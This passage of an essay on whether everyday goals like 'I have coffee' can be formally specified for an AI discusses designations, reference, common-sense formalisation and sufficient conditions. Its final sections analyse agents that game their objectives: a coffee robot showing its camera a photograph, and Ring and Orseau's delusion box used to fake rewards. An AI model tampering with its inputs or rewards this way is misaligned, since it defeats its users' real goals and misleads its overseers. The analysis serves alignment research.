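The coffee robot fits the same scheme. R is about the owner and her coffee, whereas S can contain only terms for camera frames, scale readings and motor commands. E has to contain all the knowledge that connects them, such as that whatever comes out of the kitchen machine is coffee. If a guest has filled the tank with cola, E is false. Writing E down makes such assumptions visible, so somebody can check the tank. But E and R both contain the word "coffee", and ⊢ depends only on the form of the formulas, so the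 derivation would still be valid if every "coffee" were replaced with "soup".

### Ground terms and designations

This problem hardly arises inside the computer. As Jackson notes, people may argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers built the keyboard so that there would be a definite answer. Nobody built the rest of the world that way, so a description of it needs ground terms, which its author leaves undefined and uses to define all the others. The terms "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define family relationships. A grandmother, for example, is a female parent of a parent.

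Each ground term then needs a designation, an informal rule for recognising what it stands for. Jackson's example is

$$\text{Mother}(x,y) \;\approx\; x \text{ is the genetic mother of } y.$$

The left side is formal and the right side is ordinary English. The word "genetic" is there because "mother" alone could include stepmothers, and "natural mother" could include surrogate mothers.

A familiar word can still make a bad ground term. In an airline system, for example, the term "flight" leaves it unclear whether a cancelled flight counts, whether two planes can fly one flight in two legs, and whether a busy shuttle flight can be in two planes at once. Jackson recommends designating things that people can reliably tell apart, namely planes, take-offs and landings. He then defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane.

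The definition is exact, but a trip isn't the same as a flight. A cancelled flight involves no trip, and the passengers at the gate still want to know about it. Jackson claims only that such definitions serve some of the purposes for which people use the word "flight". A drawback of his method is that an author who keeps to reliable terms may write a precise requirement about something slightly different from what the customer cares about.

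Definitions also add no new connection to the world. Suppose a warehouse's specification includes the designation "in event e, m widgets enter or leave". It can then define the expected stock as the number of widgets that have entered minus the number that have left. If 100 came in and 30 went out, the expected stock is 70, even if a thief has taken five more. To refer to the 65 widgets on the shelves, the specification needs another designation, "the number of widgets in the warehouse". Without it, the specification cannot state that the two numbers are equal, which is a claim about the world and may be false.

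Missing designations can be dangerous. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator depended on whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve, not on the valve's position. Jackson thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "the valve is shut" made the mistake easy to make.

He claims that a small number of carefully chosen designations can approximate the informal reality faithfully enough. There will always be hard cases, and no proof about the environment can be more accurate than the designations behind it. How faithful the approximation must be depends on the system and on the world it will operate in during its working life. The designation "b is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo but not for research on evolution.

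This is easy to believe for lifts and warehouses, although Jackson supports it with examples rather than measurements of how often designations fail. In practice, the column in Communications of the ACM warns, formal languages can make requirements harder to review for experts from other fields, who may be the ones to notice a bad assumption. Jackson's standard also seems to rely on hard cases turning up about as often as they always have. But if the coffee robot searches for the easiest way to satisfy the designation "a drink made from coffee beans", it may create more hard cases, for instance by stirring a pinch of instant powder into cold water.

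### Could more axioms do the work?

Designations are the only informal part of Jackson's scheme, so someone writing a specification might try to replace them with axioms. For coffee, the axioms could state that it is a liquid, that people brew it from roasted beans, that it contains caffeine, and so on, until nothing but coffee fits.

Jackson describes how people read a document without designations. They guess what a term means and test the guess against each statement. When a statement looks false, they change the guess rather than the statement, so they rarely catch an error. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used logic to make a similar point, arguing that axioms alone can never determine what their terms refer to. His simplest argument, the permutation argument, takes only three objects to illustrate.

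Let the world consist of the robot's owner, some coffee and a fern. The language has two names, a and b, a predicate C for "is coffee", and a relation H for "has". In the intended interpretation, the owner has the coffee and nobody has anything else. Now swap the coffee and the fern wherever they occur in the interpretation:

| Term | Intended interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a | the owner | the owner |
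| b | the coffee | the fern |
| C | {the coffee} | {the fern} |
| H | {(the owner, the coffee)} | {(the owner, the fern)} |

The sentence Cb was true because b named the coffee, which was in the set for C. It is still true because b now names the fern, which is now in that set. Hab and ¬Ca remain true for the same reason, and so does ∃x(Cx & Hax), the sentence for "I have coffee". More complicated sentences also keep their truth values, because these depend on the truth of the simple sentences and on quantifiers that range over the same three objects as before. Adding an axiom with a new predicate, such as "all coffee is liquid", doesn't rule out the swap, since the swap applies to the set for "liquid" as well.

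*The Limits of Realism* (Button, 2013) states this result as a general theorem that any theory with a non-trivial model has many distinct models with the same objects and the same structure. Another theorem, about completeness, shows that any consistent theory with countably many sentences has a model made only of natural numbers. This is why "I have coffee" could also come out true of 7 and the even numbers. Axioms do rule out many interpretations. For example, "Exactly one thing is coffee" excludes every interpretation in which C applies to two things. But axioms can restrict only the structure, not which objects occupy it.

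A utility function must evaluate every possible outcome, so it needs more than one true sentence. Putnam addressed this by permuting objects separately in each possible world. Button reports Vann McGee's objection that a name must pick out the same object in every world where that object exists, which excludes many of the permuted interpretations. We cannot always avoid this objection by using the same permutation in every world, because some objects, such as a particular cup of coffee, exist only in some outcomes. However, McGee's requirement is a condition on interpretations, and adding more sentences in the object language would not impose it.

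### Replies to Putnam

Putnam argued against the view that even an ideal theory of the world could be false. He claimed that anyone who holds this view must also accept that reference is radically indeterminate, which he considered absurd. Most of his critics have therefore looked outside the theory for something that connects words to things.

One candidate is causation. The owner's use of the word "coffee" has a long causal history involving coffee and none involving her fern. But Button notes that it is difficult to specify which causal connections count. The drink, its smell, a café sign and a sleepless night all cause people to say "coffee", but the word refers only to the drink. And if numbers cause nothing, causation can't explain how we refer to them.

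Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, preferred to look at the things themselves. Most of the classes that one could form are arbitrary collections, and only a few follow real similarities in nature. If somebody makes the swap from the table in the actual world, C will pick out all the coffee there is except one cupful, plus a fern. Lewis would disqualify that interpretation because the class is a jumble. He treats naturalness as a matter of degree. Properties such as mass and charge are the most natural, and others are natural to the extent that short chains of definitions lead to them from these. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between natural classes and making our theory true. (AI researchers have since asked whether machines and people will converge on the same natural concepts.)

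Button objects that this sounds like an article of faith, because it is a mystery what determines how natural a property is, and nothing guarantees that one interpretation beats all the others. Lewis himself expected some indeterminacy to remain. For the coffee robot, naturalness would help rule out interpretations involving ferns, but it is hard to see how naturalness could settle whether cold dregs count as coffee, or whether a person has the coffee she left in another room.

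Putnam had a general reply, known as "just more theory". The claim that causation fixes reference is itself another sentence, something like "'coffee' refers to whatever causes our use of 'coffee' in the right way". Once that sentence is part of the theory, a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other terms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* summarizes the change in Putnam's view: causation had once anchored language in reality for him, but it became just another relation.

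Lewis answers that this misunderstands the proposal. An interpretation must actually conform to the causal or natural constraint, which is a much stronger condition than making a *sentence about* the constraint true. He grants that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in each new answer refer to and never lose the debate, but an account of reference can be true even if its defender can't win the argument by stating it.

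Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, since Putnam's reply assumes that only what we say can constrain reference. But both accept that adding a sentence about causation or naturalness to the axioms does not fix what the axioms' terms refer to, and this matters more to someone writing a specification. If Lewis is right, the world fixes reference, and the specification's writer cannot do so through the text.

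This also explains why designations work. "The genetic mother of y" is as much a string of symbols as Mother(x, y), but its readers already speak English, and their words already refer to things. Lewis describes the same arrangement when a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The new name gets its reference from old words, so the method doesn't explain how the first words got theirs. An engineer can leave that question to philosophers as long as people read her designations, but not if a machine has to recognise coffee by itself.

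### A formal semantics for English

Meanwhile, logicians had made English itself look much more formal. In *English as a Formal Language* (1970), Richard Montague denied that natural and formal languages differ in any important theoretical way. He then gave exact rules for fragments of English, most famously in *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973). Each rule for combining expressions is paired with a rule for combining their meanings, so the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the order in which the rules combine them.

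Take "the owner has some coffee". In a simplified version of Montague's notation, "some coffee" stands for a function that takes a property Q and yields ∃x(Cx & Qx), which is true if some coffee has the property. "The owner has" supplies the property of being something that a has, or Hax. Putting the second into the first gives

$$\exists x\,(Cx \;\&\; Hax),$$

the formula from which the coffee objective started. The method also accounts for ambiguity. "A robot serves every guest" has two derivations, one in which a single robot serves everybody and one in which different guests may have different robots.

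Montague showed how to translate English sentences into logical formulas, at least for the fragments of English he treated. This is a substantial answer to the worry that ordinary sentences are too messy for logic. But he gives a definite meaning only to words like "every" and "some". He translates the noun "coffee" as a constant that stands for a function, which yields the things that are coffee in each possible world at each time, but he doesn't specify which function it is. He also adds a few axioms that link words to each other, for instance that to seek something is to try to find it, but these remain true under Putnam's swap.

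Montague's semantics explains how sentences get their meanings from words, so two people can agree on every detail of it and still disagree about whether the stuff in the mug is coffee. Even a perfect translator from English into logic would therefore produce a formula whose basic terms still need designations.

### The same question asked of a machine

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad noted that a computer manipulates symbols by their shapes, and people interpret the results. He asked how the symbols could mean something to the system itself, independently of those people. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters using other characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. A bigger dictionary would only add more such entries. Adding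 axioms to a specification fails to connect its terms to the world for much the same reason.

Harnad's proposed solution starts with sensory input. The system first forms representations that resemble this input, such as the shape that a horse projects onto the eye. It then learns from many examples to detect the features that horses share and other things lack. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for this task. The name "horse" is attached to the resulting ability to recognise horses. The system can then combine names that have been grounded in this way. If it can recognise horses and stripes, the description "a horse with stripes" enables it to recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

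The structure is close to Jackson's, with "horse" and "stripes" as the ground terms and "zebra" as a defined one. The difference is in who applies the recognition rule. Jackson writes it in English for a person to read, whereas Harnad wants the machine to have the ability to recognise the thing. (Whether a language model trained on text can acquire such an ability is a matter of dispute.)

Harnad's proposal would connect a machine's symbols to the world without relying on a human reader, but it would not by itself ensure that the connection is the one people intended. A detector that has learned to respond to dark liquid in mugs has a well-grounded symbol, but that symbol stands for any dark liquid in a mug, including cola. Similarly, the indicator at Three Mile Island was connected to the world, but it tracked the current in the electromagnet rather than the position of the valve.

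## Can an everyday goal be defined from the bottom up?

Jackson's designations connect ground terms to the world only because a person reads them and recognises what they describe. A bottom-up definition would not need that person, because it would build the everyday notion entirely from terms that are already exact, such as those of physics. This approach should be most likely to work for a substance with a simple chemical structure.

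### Diamond

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as physically possible, given vast computing power. He picked diamond because it seemed easy to define, so nobody could blame the remaining difficulties on the complexity of human values. A carbon atom, in his definition, is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while covalent bonds (shared electrons) join it to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history h of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this condition:

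$$U(h) = \sum_{c} \int \mathbf{1}[\,n_c(\tau) = 4\,]\; d\tau$$

Here c ranges over the carbon atoms in h, τ is the time on a clock that travels with the atom, and n_c(τ) is the number of other carbon atoms bonded to c at that time. The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Ten atoms that meet the condition for three years contribute thirty atom-years.

An earlier version of the definition apparently gave the wrong number of neighbouring atoms. A reader quotes it in a comment as "exactly three other carbon atoms" and asks whether this should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three carbon neighbours, so an agent with the earlier objective would have filled the universe with graphite.

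Once the number is corrected, isotopes cause little trouble. The definition includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, but an atom stops contributing to the sum once it has seven protons.

Surfaces and impurities make the definition slightly too strict. An atom on the face of a crystal has three carbon neighbours or fewer, so it doesn't count. This excludes roughly one atom in two million in a cube one millimetre across, but about a quarter of the atoms in a cube two nanometres across. Natural diamonds often contain nitrogen atoms in place of some carbon atoms. Each nitrogen atom removes five positions from the count, its own and those of its four neighbours, which are left with only three carbon neighbours. A jeweller would include all these atoms in the stone's weight, though for most purposes the difference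 hardly matters.

"Bound" is harder to define, because electron sharing comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky leaves the exact criterion to the reader. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.154 nanometres apart, so one could call two carbon atoms bound when they are less than 0.17 nanometres apart. But atoms in a hot, dense liquid can come that close for an instant, so the definition would also have to include how long they must stay that close.

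The definition is also too loose. In polyisobutylene, the main ingredient of the butyl rubber in bicycle inner tubes, one in four carbon atoms is bonded to exactly four others. By this definition, a hundred grams of polyisobutylene contains about 21 grams of diamond, or more than 100 carats.

Yudkowsky anticipates faults of this general kind. He accepts any crisp definition as long as it has no "unforeseen maximum", meaning something that scores highest but that people would not call diamond. Rubber is not such a maximum, because an agent with a fixed stock of carbon scores about four times as much by making diamond, where nearly every atom counts, as by making rubber. But an agent whose objective is to deliver 100 carats as cheaply as possible would deliver rubber.

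One repair is to count an atom only if its four carbon neighbours also have four carbon neighbours each. This excludes the rubber, in which qualifying atoms are never next to each other. But it also excludes another layer of atoms at every surface, and each nitrogen atom now removes 17 positions from the count instead of five. Hexagonal diamond, a rare crystal in which every carbon atom also has four carbon neighbours, still qualifies, and whoever writes the definition has to decide whether it should.

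A definition of diamond only a few lines long comes close, and a chemist can find and repair its faults. What counts as a fault still depends on people's intuitive idea of diamond, which the formula doesn't contain. In another comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that making diamond is much easier than what we really care about. Separately from the definition, the agent would also have to find carbon atoms in a world model it had learned for itself and cope with discoveries in physics.

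### Coffee, and having it

Coffee has no comparable structure. It is nearly 99 per cent water, and the rest is a mixture of hundreds of compounds that varies with the bean, the roast and the brewing. Caffeine can't define it, because decaffeinated coffee is still coffee and tea also contains caffeine. A long list of permitted ranges for the main compounds could probably separate most coffee from most other drinks.

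However, the owner wants something to drink, which adds conditions that are not about coffee. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) gives the example of a robot waiter fetching a drink at a party. The robot should know not to use a glass that is broken or dirty, or that has soap or a cockroach in it. Each of these conditions is physical, and someone writing the definition could add them one at a time, but it is hard to say when the list would be complete.

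"Having" the coffee depends on even more. Suppose two cups on a café table are physically identical, but the robot's owner paid for one and a stranger paid for the other. Measuring the cups can't reveal which coffee is hers, because that depends on who paid for it earlier and on the laws and customs that make payment matter. Having coffee also depends on its purpose. If a laboratory sent her a cup of coffee to test for pesticides, she would still say that she has no coffee, even with the cup in her hands.

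Ownership and purpose could still be entirely physical. The author can include the rest of the café in the definition, along with its recent past and the brains of its customers. But she then has to define "paid", "law" and "intends" in terms of arrangements of atoms, and each looks harder to define than "coffee". It might be easier to start with common-sense notions as ground terms, but there is little existing work on ownership to build on. Davis counts social institutions among the domains where researchers know little about how to represent common-sense knowledge.

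### Naive physics

Researchers have worked much more on everyday physics. In his 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto", Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, as McDermott (1987) recounts in *A critique of pure reason*. The theory was to cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena, with many facts for every concept. Hayes thought a sparser theory would fail to determine what its terms mean. (By Putnam's argument, even a very dense theory determines only their structure.) Hayes wanted to postpone all programming until the theory was largely complete, because the compromises that make a program run tend to damage the theory behind it.

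Hayes worked out one part in detail, an ontology for liquids. It describes events as "histories", which are four-dimensional pieces of space and time. According to Davis, one inference it justifies is that a closed bathtub will eventually overflow if water keeps flowing into it.

Simplified axioms of the kind that later theories of liquids use show how such a proof can go. Let Place(t, x) be the region that x occupies at time t. For any body of liquid w, any solid object s and any times t and t′,

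$$\text{Vol}(\text{Place}(t,w)) = \text{Vol}(\text{Place}(t',w))$$

$$\neg\,\text{Overlap}(\text{Place}(t,w),\ \text{Place}(t,s))$$

In words, a body of liquid keeps its volume and never occupies the same space as a solid. By another axiom, liquids move continuously, without jumps. Suppose a tub with its plug in holds 200 litres up to the rim, and the tap delivers 10 litres a minute. After 21 minutes, 210 litres have entered, and they still take up 210 litres. None of the water can be inside the enamel or have jumped through it, so at least 10 litres must be above the rim or over the side. The axioms so far allow a column of water to stand above the tub, and ruling that out requires further axioms about gravity and support.

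Proofs like this need very little information. Davis describes a closed can, half full of sand, being shaken a few times. One can prove in a logical theory that the sand stays in the can. A simulation would need the exact shape and starting position of every grain and have to follow every collision.

Everyday goals are hard to define from the bottom up because ordinary words cover so many different cases. Davis points out that "in" expresses different relations in "the soup is in the bowl", "Boise is in Idaho" and "there is a crack in the bowl". Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room.

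Simple conclusions can also take many axioms. Davis sets out to prove that when a drop in the water level splits a lake in two, fish in one half can no longer meet fish in the other. He uses eight premises, plus axioms about space and motion that he leaves out. One premise is that a fish is always inside a lake, which he calls "something of a cheat" because a fish out of water actually soon dies. He estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

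Hayes wanted a committee to divide up the concepts and meet to merge the results, but the committee never met, and few researchers took up the work. By 2017, Davis judged that only the representation of time was close to solved. He called the logic-based literature on everyday physics small and "somewhat scattershot", and noted that a significant part of it was his own.

### Cracking an egg

Davis himself proposed one of the best-known tests in 1997, and Miller and Morgenstern include it in their *Problem Page*, a collection of common-sense challenges. A cook cracks a raw egg against a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the halves of the shell apart. A solution should explain why the contents end up in the bowl with the yolk unbroken. It should also handle variants in which the bowl is upside down or made of loose-leaf paper, or the egg is hard-boiled or replaced by a coconut. The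 core of the theory must be reusable for other problems.

Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a formal solution in 1998, and two of them later returned to the problem. Morgenstern (2001), in *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems*, took 52 journal pages, and Shanahan (2004), in *An attempt to formalise a non-trivial benchmark problem in common sense reasoning*, took 25. Shanahan used the event calculus, a logic with predicates such as Happens(e, t), for "event e happens at time t", and Initiates(e, f, t), for "event e at time t makes f true". A first step might read

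$$\text{Initiates}(\text{Hit}(\textit{egg},\textit{bowl}),\ \text{Cracked}(\textit{egg}),\ t).$$

This also applies to a gentle tap and to a bowl of soft clay, so it needs conditions on the force and the materials, and those conditions need their own axioms.

The 52 pages still left gaps. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, report that Morgenstern found it difficult to describe adequately in logic how the liquid flows from the egg into the bowl, or how an object falls. Shanahan also asked how a robot's interaction with the world might ground the symbols in his formalisation, so the axioms did not by themselves connect the symbol "egg" to real eggs. Miller and Morgenstern cite Davis's opinion that very few problems in the whole collection were solvable without considerable simplification. One of the two he thought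 solvable was about planning a surprise birthday present.

Johnston and Williams used simulation instead. They built a shell from 60 particles and 90 springs that snap when stretched too far, so cracks appear without any axiom about cracking. They claim that their system handles variants better than the logical solutions do, but acknowledge that there is no standard quantitative measure of this. The system still needs a rule that says which states of the springs count as "cracked", so a simulation can predict an outcome, but somebody has to define the concept used to judge it.

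A theory of egg-cracking has to predict what will happen if the bowl is made of paper, whereas someone defining a goal needs only a test for the final state and can leave the prediction to the machine. The goal should therefore be easier to formalise than the theory, but perhaps not by much, since a test such as "the contents are in the bowl and the yolk is unbroken" relies on several of the concepts that made the theory hard.

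### Cyc and the critique of pure reason

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023, and its staff entered millions of statements in that time. Johnston and Williams place it among the projects that gain breadth by using looser representations, which "support and embrace inconsistency" because people are inconsistent too. Inconsistency is a disadvantage for specification because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A definition of "having coffee" would be safe only in a part of Cyc that contained no contradictions.

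In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus call the field's overall progress "frustratingly slow", although they identify four areas in which it was substantial. In 2017, 33 years after Cyc began, Davis wrote that most successful AI applications avoided common-sense knowledge entirely. These judgments cover the wider field, not Cyc alone, but they would be surprising if decades of work on Cyc had produced a common-sense theory that others could simply use.

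McDermott argued in 1987 that the logical approach rested on a mistake. According to Reichgelt (1987), who reviewed the paper, McDermott was attacking a position he had once shared with Hayes and John McCarthy. Hayes's plan assumes that much everyday reasoning is deductive. If it is, one can judge a set of axioms by what follows from them, without writing a program. McDermott denied that most reasoning is deductive. Someone who finds a warm, empty pot in the kitchen concludes that somebody has made coffee, but this doesn't follow from any plausible axioms, because somebody might only have rinsed the pot with hot water. If reasoning goes beyond deduction, he argued, nobody can tell whether the axioms are adequate until a program uses them.

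The replies were mixed. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's observations but thought he was giving up too much. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, first wanted to know what "logicism" was. Hewitt (1986), in the draft *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, found the critique valuable but "somewhat superficial". *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), from McCarthy's files, agrees that Hayes was on the wrong track, but for the narrower reason that basing everything on four-dimensional histories encumbers most everyday reasoning. It isn't obvious what general framework should replace them. Defenders of logic could also point to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a reasoner could conclude that "somebody made coffee" and withdraw that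 conclusion after learning about the rinsing.

McDermott's attack on deduction is a limited objection to defining a goal from the bottom up, because the definition has to fix which outcomes count, and the machine can reason about them by any method. His point about testing is more serious. Someone who reads through her own axioms will probably think of the cases she had in mind when she wrote them, and those are unlikely to include a rubber inner tube.

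### Concepts without definitions

Ludwig Wittgenstein had given a more general reason for pessimism in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he asked what all games have in common. Many have several players or end with winners and losers, but patience is played alone, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. He concluded that games share only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. If so, no list of conditions is both necessary (every game meets them) and sufficient (only games meet them all).

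Jerry Fodor thought that nearly all attempts to define everyday words have problems like those he found with the verb "paint" in *The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy* (1981). If painting something means covering its surface with paint, then a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders has painted them, which is wrong. Adding that a person must do it intentionally isn't enough, because Michelangelo intentionally covered his brush's surface with paint when he dipped it, and he wasn't painting the brush. We could also require that covering the surface be the main purpose of the act, but then we would need a definition of "main purpose".

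Hayes's "handle problem", from Miller and Morgenstern's collection, is an engineering example of the same point. The problem is to characterise handles in general, so that a program could infer from a part's shape whether it can serve as one. A simple rectangular projection can be a drawer handle but is unsuitable for lifting something heavy. A piece of rope attached at one end will do for a door. Shape is not enough to identify a handle, because what counts as one depends on what people use it for.

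These arguments generalise from failed attempts at definition, and later attempts sometimes do better. The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that to play a game is to make a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which covers the card game patience and arguably the child with the ball. But this definition would not help a machine much, because "voluntary" and "unnecessary" are no easier to define in physical terms than "game" is.

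### Conditions that are only good enough

An engineer can reply that the definition of a goal doesn't have to give a necessary condition. The owner wants one cup of coffee, so her definition can exclude most of the coffee in the world as long as whatever satisfies it is coffee she can drink.

Suppose she writes: "At nine o'clock, the mug on my desk holds 200 to 300 millilitres of brown liquid at 55 to 65 °C, which is at least 98 per cent water and contains 80 to 120 milligrams of caffeine." With invented prices, the robot might find these ways to satisfy it:

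| Method | Cost | Is it coffee to drink? |
|---|---|---|
| Brew fresh beans | 40 cents | yes |
| Stir instant coffee into hot water | 10 cents | yes |
| Stir a caffeine tablet and brown dye into hot water | 6 cents | no |
| Reheat yesterday's dregs from the sink, with some washing-up liquid | 1 cent | no |

The definition works when the robot can only brew beans or stir in instant coffee, because it then makes instant coffee. If it searches more widely for the cheapest method, it serves the dregs. If the owner then forbids detergent, it uses the caffeine tablet instead.

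Strictly speaking, her condition was never sufficient. If a condition guarantees drinkable coffee, there is no way to meet it without drinkable coffee, however long the machine searches. The engineer's reply is therefore logically correct, but it requires more of the author than it seems to, because she has to be right about everything the machine could bring about, not only what normally happens in kitchens.

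A simple model shows how quickly search exposes a small error. Suppose that each candidate the robot considers has a probability ε of being an unintended one that passes the test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one turns up among n candidates is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a thousand, this probability is about 1 per cent for ten candidates, 63 per cent for a thousand, and over 99.99 per cent for ten thousand. The robot will choose the unintended candidate whenever it is the cheapest, which it often will be, because leaving out the expensive part of the real thing saves money.

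Forgery needn't be the cheapest way to meet the specification, though, and this gives the engineer a better defence. The owner could ask for a sealed bottle of a particular brand of cold coffee. Forging one bottle and its seal costs far more than buying one for 3 dollars, so even a robot that thinks of forgery will go to the shop. Banknotes rely on the same principle, since they can be copied but are expensive to copy well. The defence depends on the quantity ordered and the technology available. If a forging line costs 5,000 dollars to set up and 50 cents per bottle to run, forgery becomes cheaper once the order exceeds 2,000 bottles.

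A merely sufficient definition can therefore work well when the machine has few options, or when the intended way of meeting the definition is also the easiest. Neither condition is likely to last if the machine becomes more capable while the definition stays the same.

### No definition, or one that nobody can find?

The failures in this section could mean that everyday goals have no bottom-up definition, or that one exists but is too long or too hard for people to find. If enough basic facts settle whether a goal is met, some definition must exist. Suppose that 10,000 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen and its surroundings always determine whether the owner has coffee. A table with a verdict for each combination of facts would then be an exact definition. It would have 2^10,000 rows, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could write it out. Some cases, perhaps a mouthful of cold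 dregs, have no right verdict. The table could give either verdict in those cases, so vagueness allows many acceptable tables and doesn't rule out a definition.

Wittgenstein's and Fodor's arguments don't affect such a table, because they concern short definitions in simpler terms. The evidence from AI also suggests that the task is difficult more than impossible. As far as Davis knows, the geometry of three-dimensional space can in principle define every spatial relation that common-sense reasoning needs. But he finds no theory that represents these relations elegantly and lets a program reason with them efficiently. The formalisations in his fish example and Morgenstern's egg example similarly grow long and still leave things out.

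It is less clear how hard the task is. By the late 1990s, hardly more than a dozen AI researchers had done the kind of work Hayes had in mind, so the slow progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. Cyc is the main evidence against that explanation, but it was one project with one approach. Nobody has proved a minimum length for a definition of "I have coffee".

If a definition is too long for people to write, a machine might still find it, as training already does for image recognisers. But nobody can read through a recogniser's millions of parameters and spot a mistake, the way a chemist can read Yudkowsky's definition of diamond and notice that it also covers rubber.

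## Can the objective be defined over what the AI observes?

A camera frame is a grid of numbers in the robot's memory, and a program can test it by exact rules. The owner could therefore train an image recogniser, freeze it, and define the objective as the number of frames that the recogniser labels "coffee". She would not have to define coffee in terms of atoms, and every possible stream of frames would have a definite score. But the score depends only on the frames, so a high score would not guarantee that she gets a drink.

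### An agent that maximises its inputs

The best-studied agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in any environment a computer program could simulate. Its inventor, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it in a single line, which is easier to read as two formulas:

$$w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\;q(a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

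$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\; \sum_{x_k}\, \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots\, \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\, w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action in cycle t, and $x_t$ is the input it then receives, an observation together with a reward $r_t$. The first formula gives every possible sequence of inputs a weight w. Its sum runs over all programs q that, given the agent's actions, make a universal computer output that sequence. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and AIXI drops it once its output differs from the inputs received. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ(q), so if a 100-bit program and a 103-bit program both reproduce all the inputs so far, the shorter one counts eight times as much. In the second formula, the bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. The sums outside the bracket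 average over possible inputs, and the maxima reflect the assumption that AIXI will also choose its later actions well.

No computer can do this calculation exactly, although it can approximate the result. AIXI is a theoretical ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in what sense it is optimal. Other agents may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights.

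An author who doesn't want to use rewards can replace the bracket with another function of the observations, such as the number of frames labelled "diamond". The formula still determines what the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over the whole history of actions and inputs, partly because alignment may require an objective that users can specify. Such a function may also have to score histories that end early, because some of the programs stop predicting. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point.

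The amount of diamond in the world isn't part of any history, so the author can't simply put it in the bracket. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from a reference site on AI alignment, traces the difficulty to the programs. We know what their outputs mean, because these have to match the bits from AIXI's webcam. But AIXI treats everything else inside a program as a black box, and there is no general rule for getting a number of diamonds from an arbitrary program that predicts well. If the author asks for pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI can build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures.

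### Coffee or a picture of coffee

Suppose the coffee robot starts with an empty cup and can either brew coffee, which succeeds nine times in ten, or put a photograph of a full cup in front of its camera, which always succeeds.

| Action | Probability that the frame shows coffee | Probability that the cup contains coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Brew coffee | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Put up the photograph | 1 | 0 |

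If the objective gives 1 for a frame showing coffee, brewing has an expected value of 0.9 and putting up the photograph has an expected value of 1, so the robot chooses the photograph. If the objective gives 1 for coffee in the cup, brewing still has an expected value of 0.9 but the photograph has 0, so the robot brews. Even if brewing worked 99 times in 100, the photograph would have the higher expected value under the first objective.

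The robot cannot see the state of the cup directly, so it has to infer it. With the photograph up, the frame shows coffee whether the cup is full or empty, so the frame is no evidence either way. If the robot had estimated a 5 per cent chance that somebody had since filled the cup, its estimate should still be 5 per cent after it looks at the photograph.

An objective over the inferred state also gives the robot a reason to keep its view clear. Suppose it has time for two attempts, and brewing into a full cup makes a mess and leaves no drinkable coffee. With a clear view, the robot can check the cup and brew again only if the first attempt failed, which raises the probability of coffee to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the photograph blocks its view, it can't tell whether the first attempt worked, so its best option is to stop there, and the probability of coffee stays at 0.9.

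### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of the photograph. Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent supplies a small program, which the box runs on whatever the environment sends. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that resemble AIXI but have different objectives.

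| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The rewards in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
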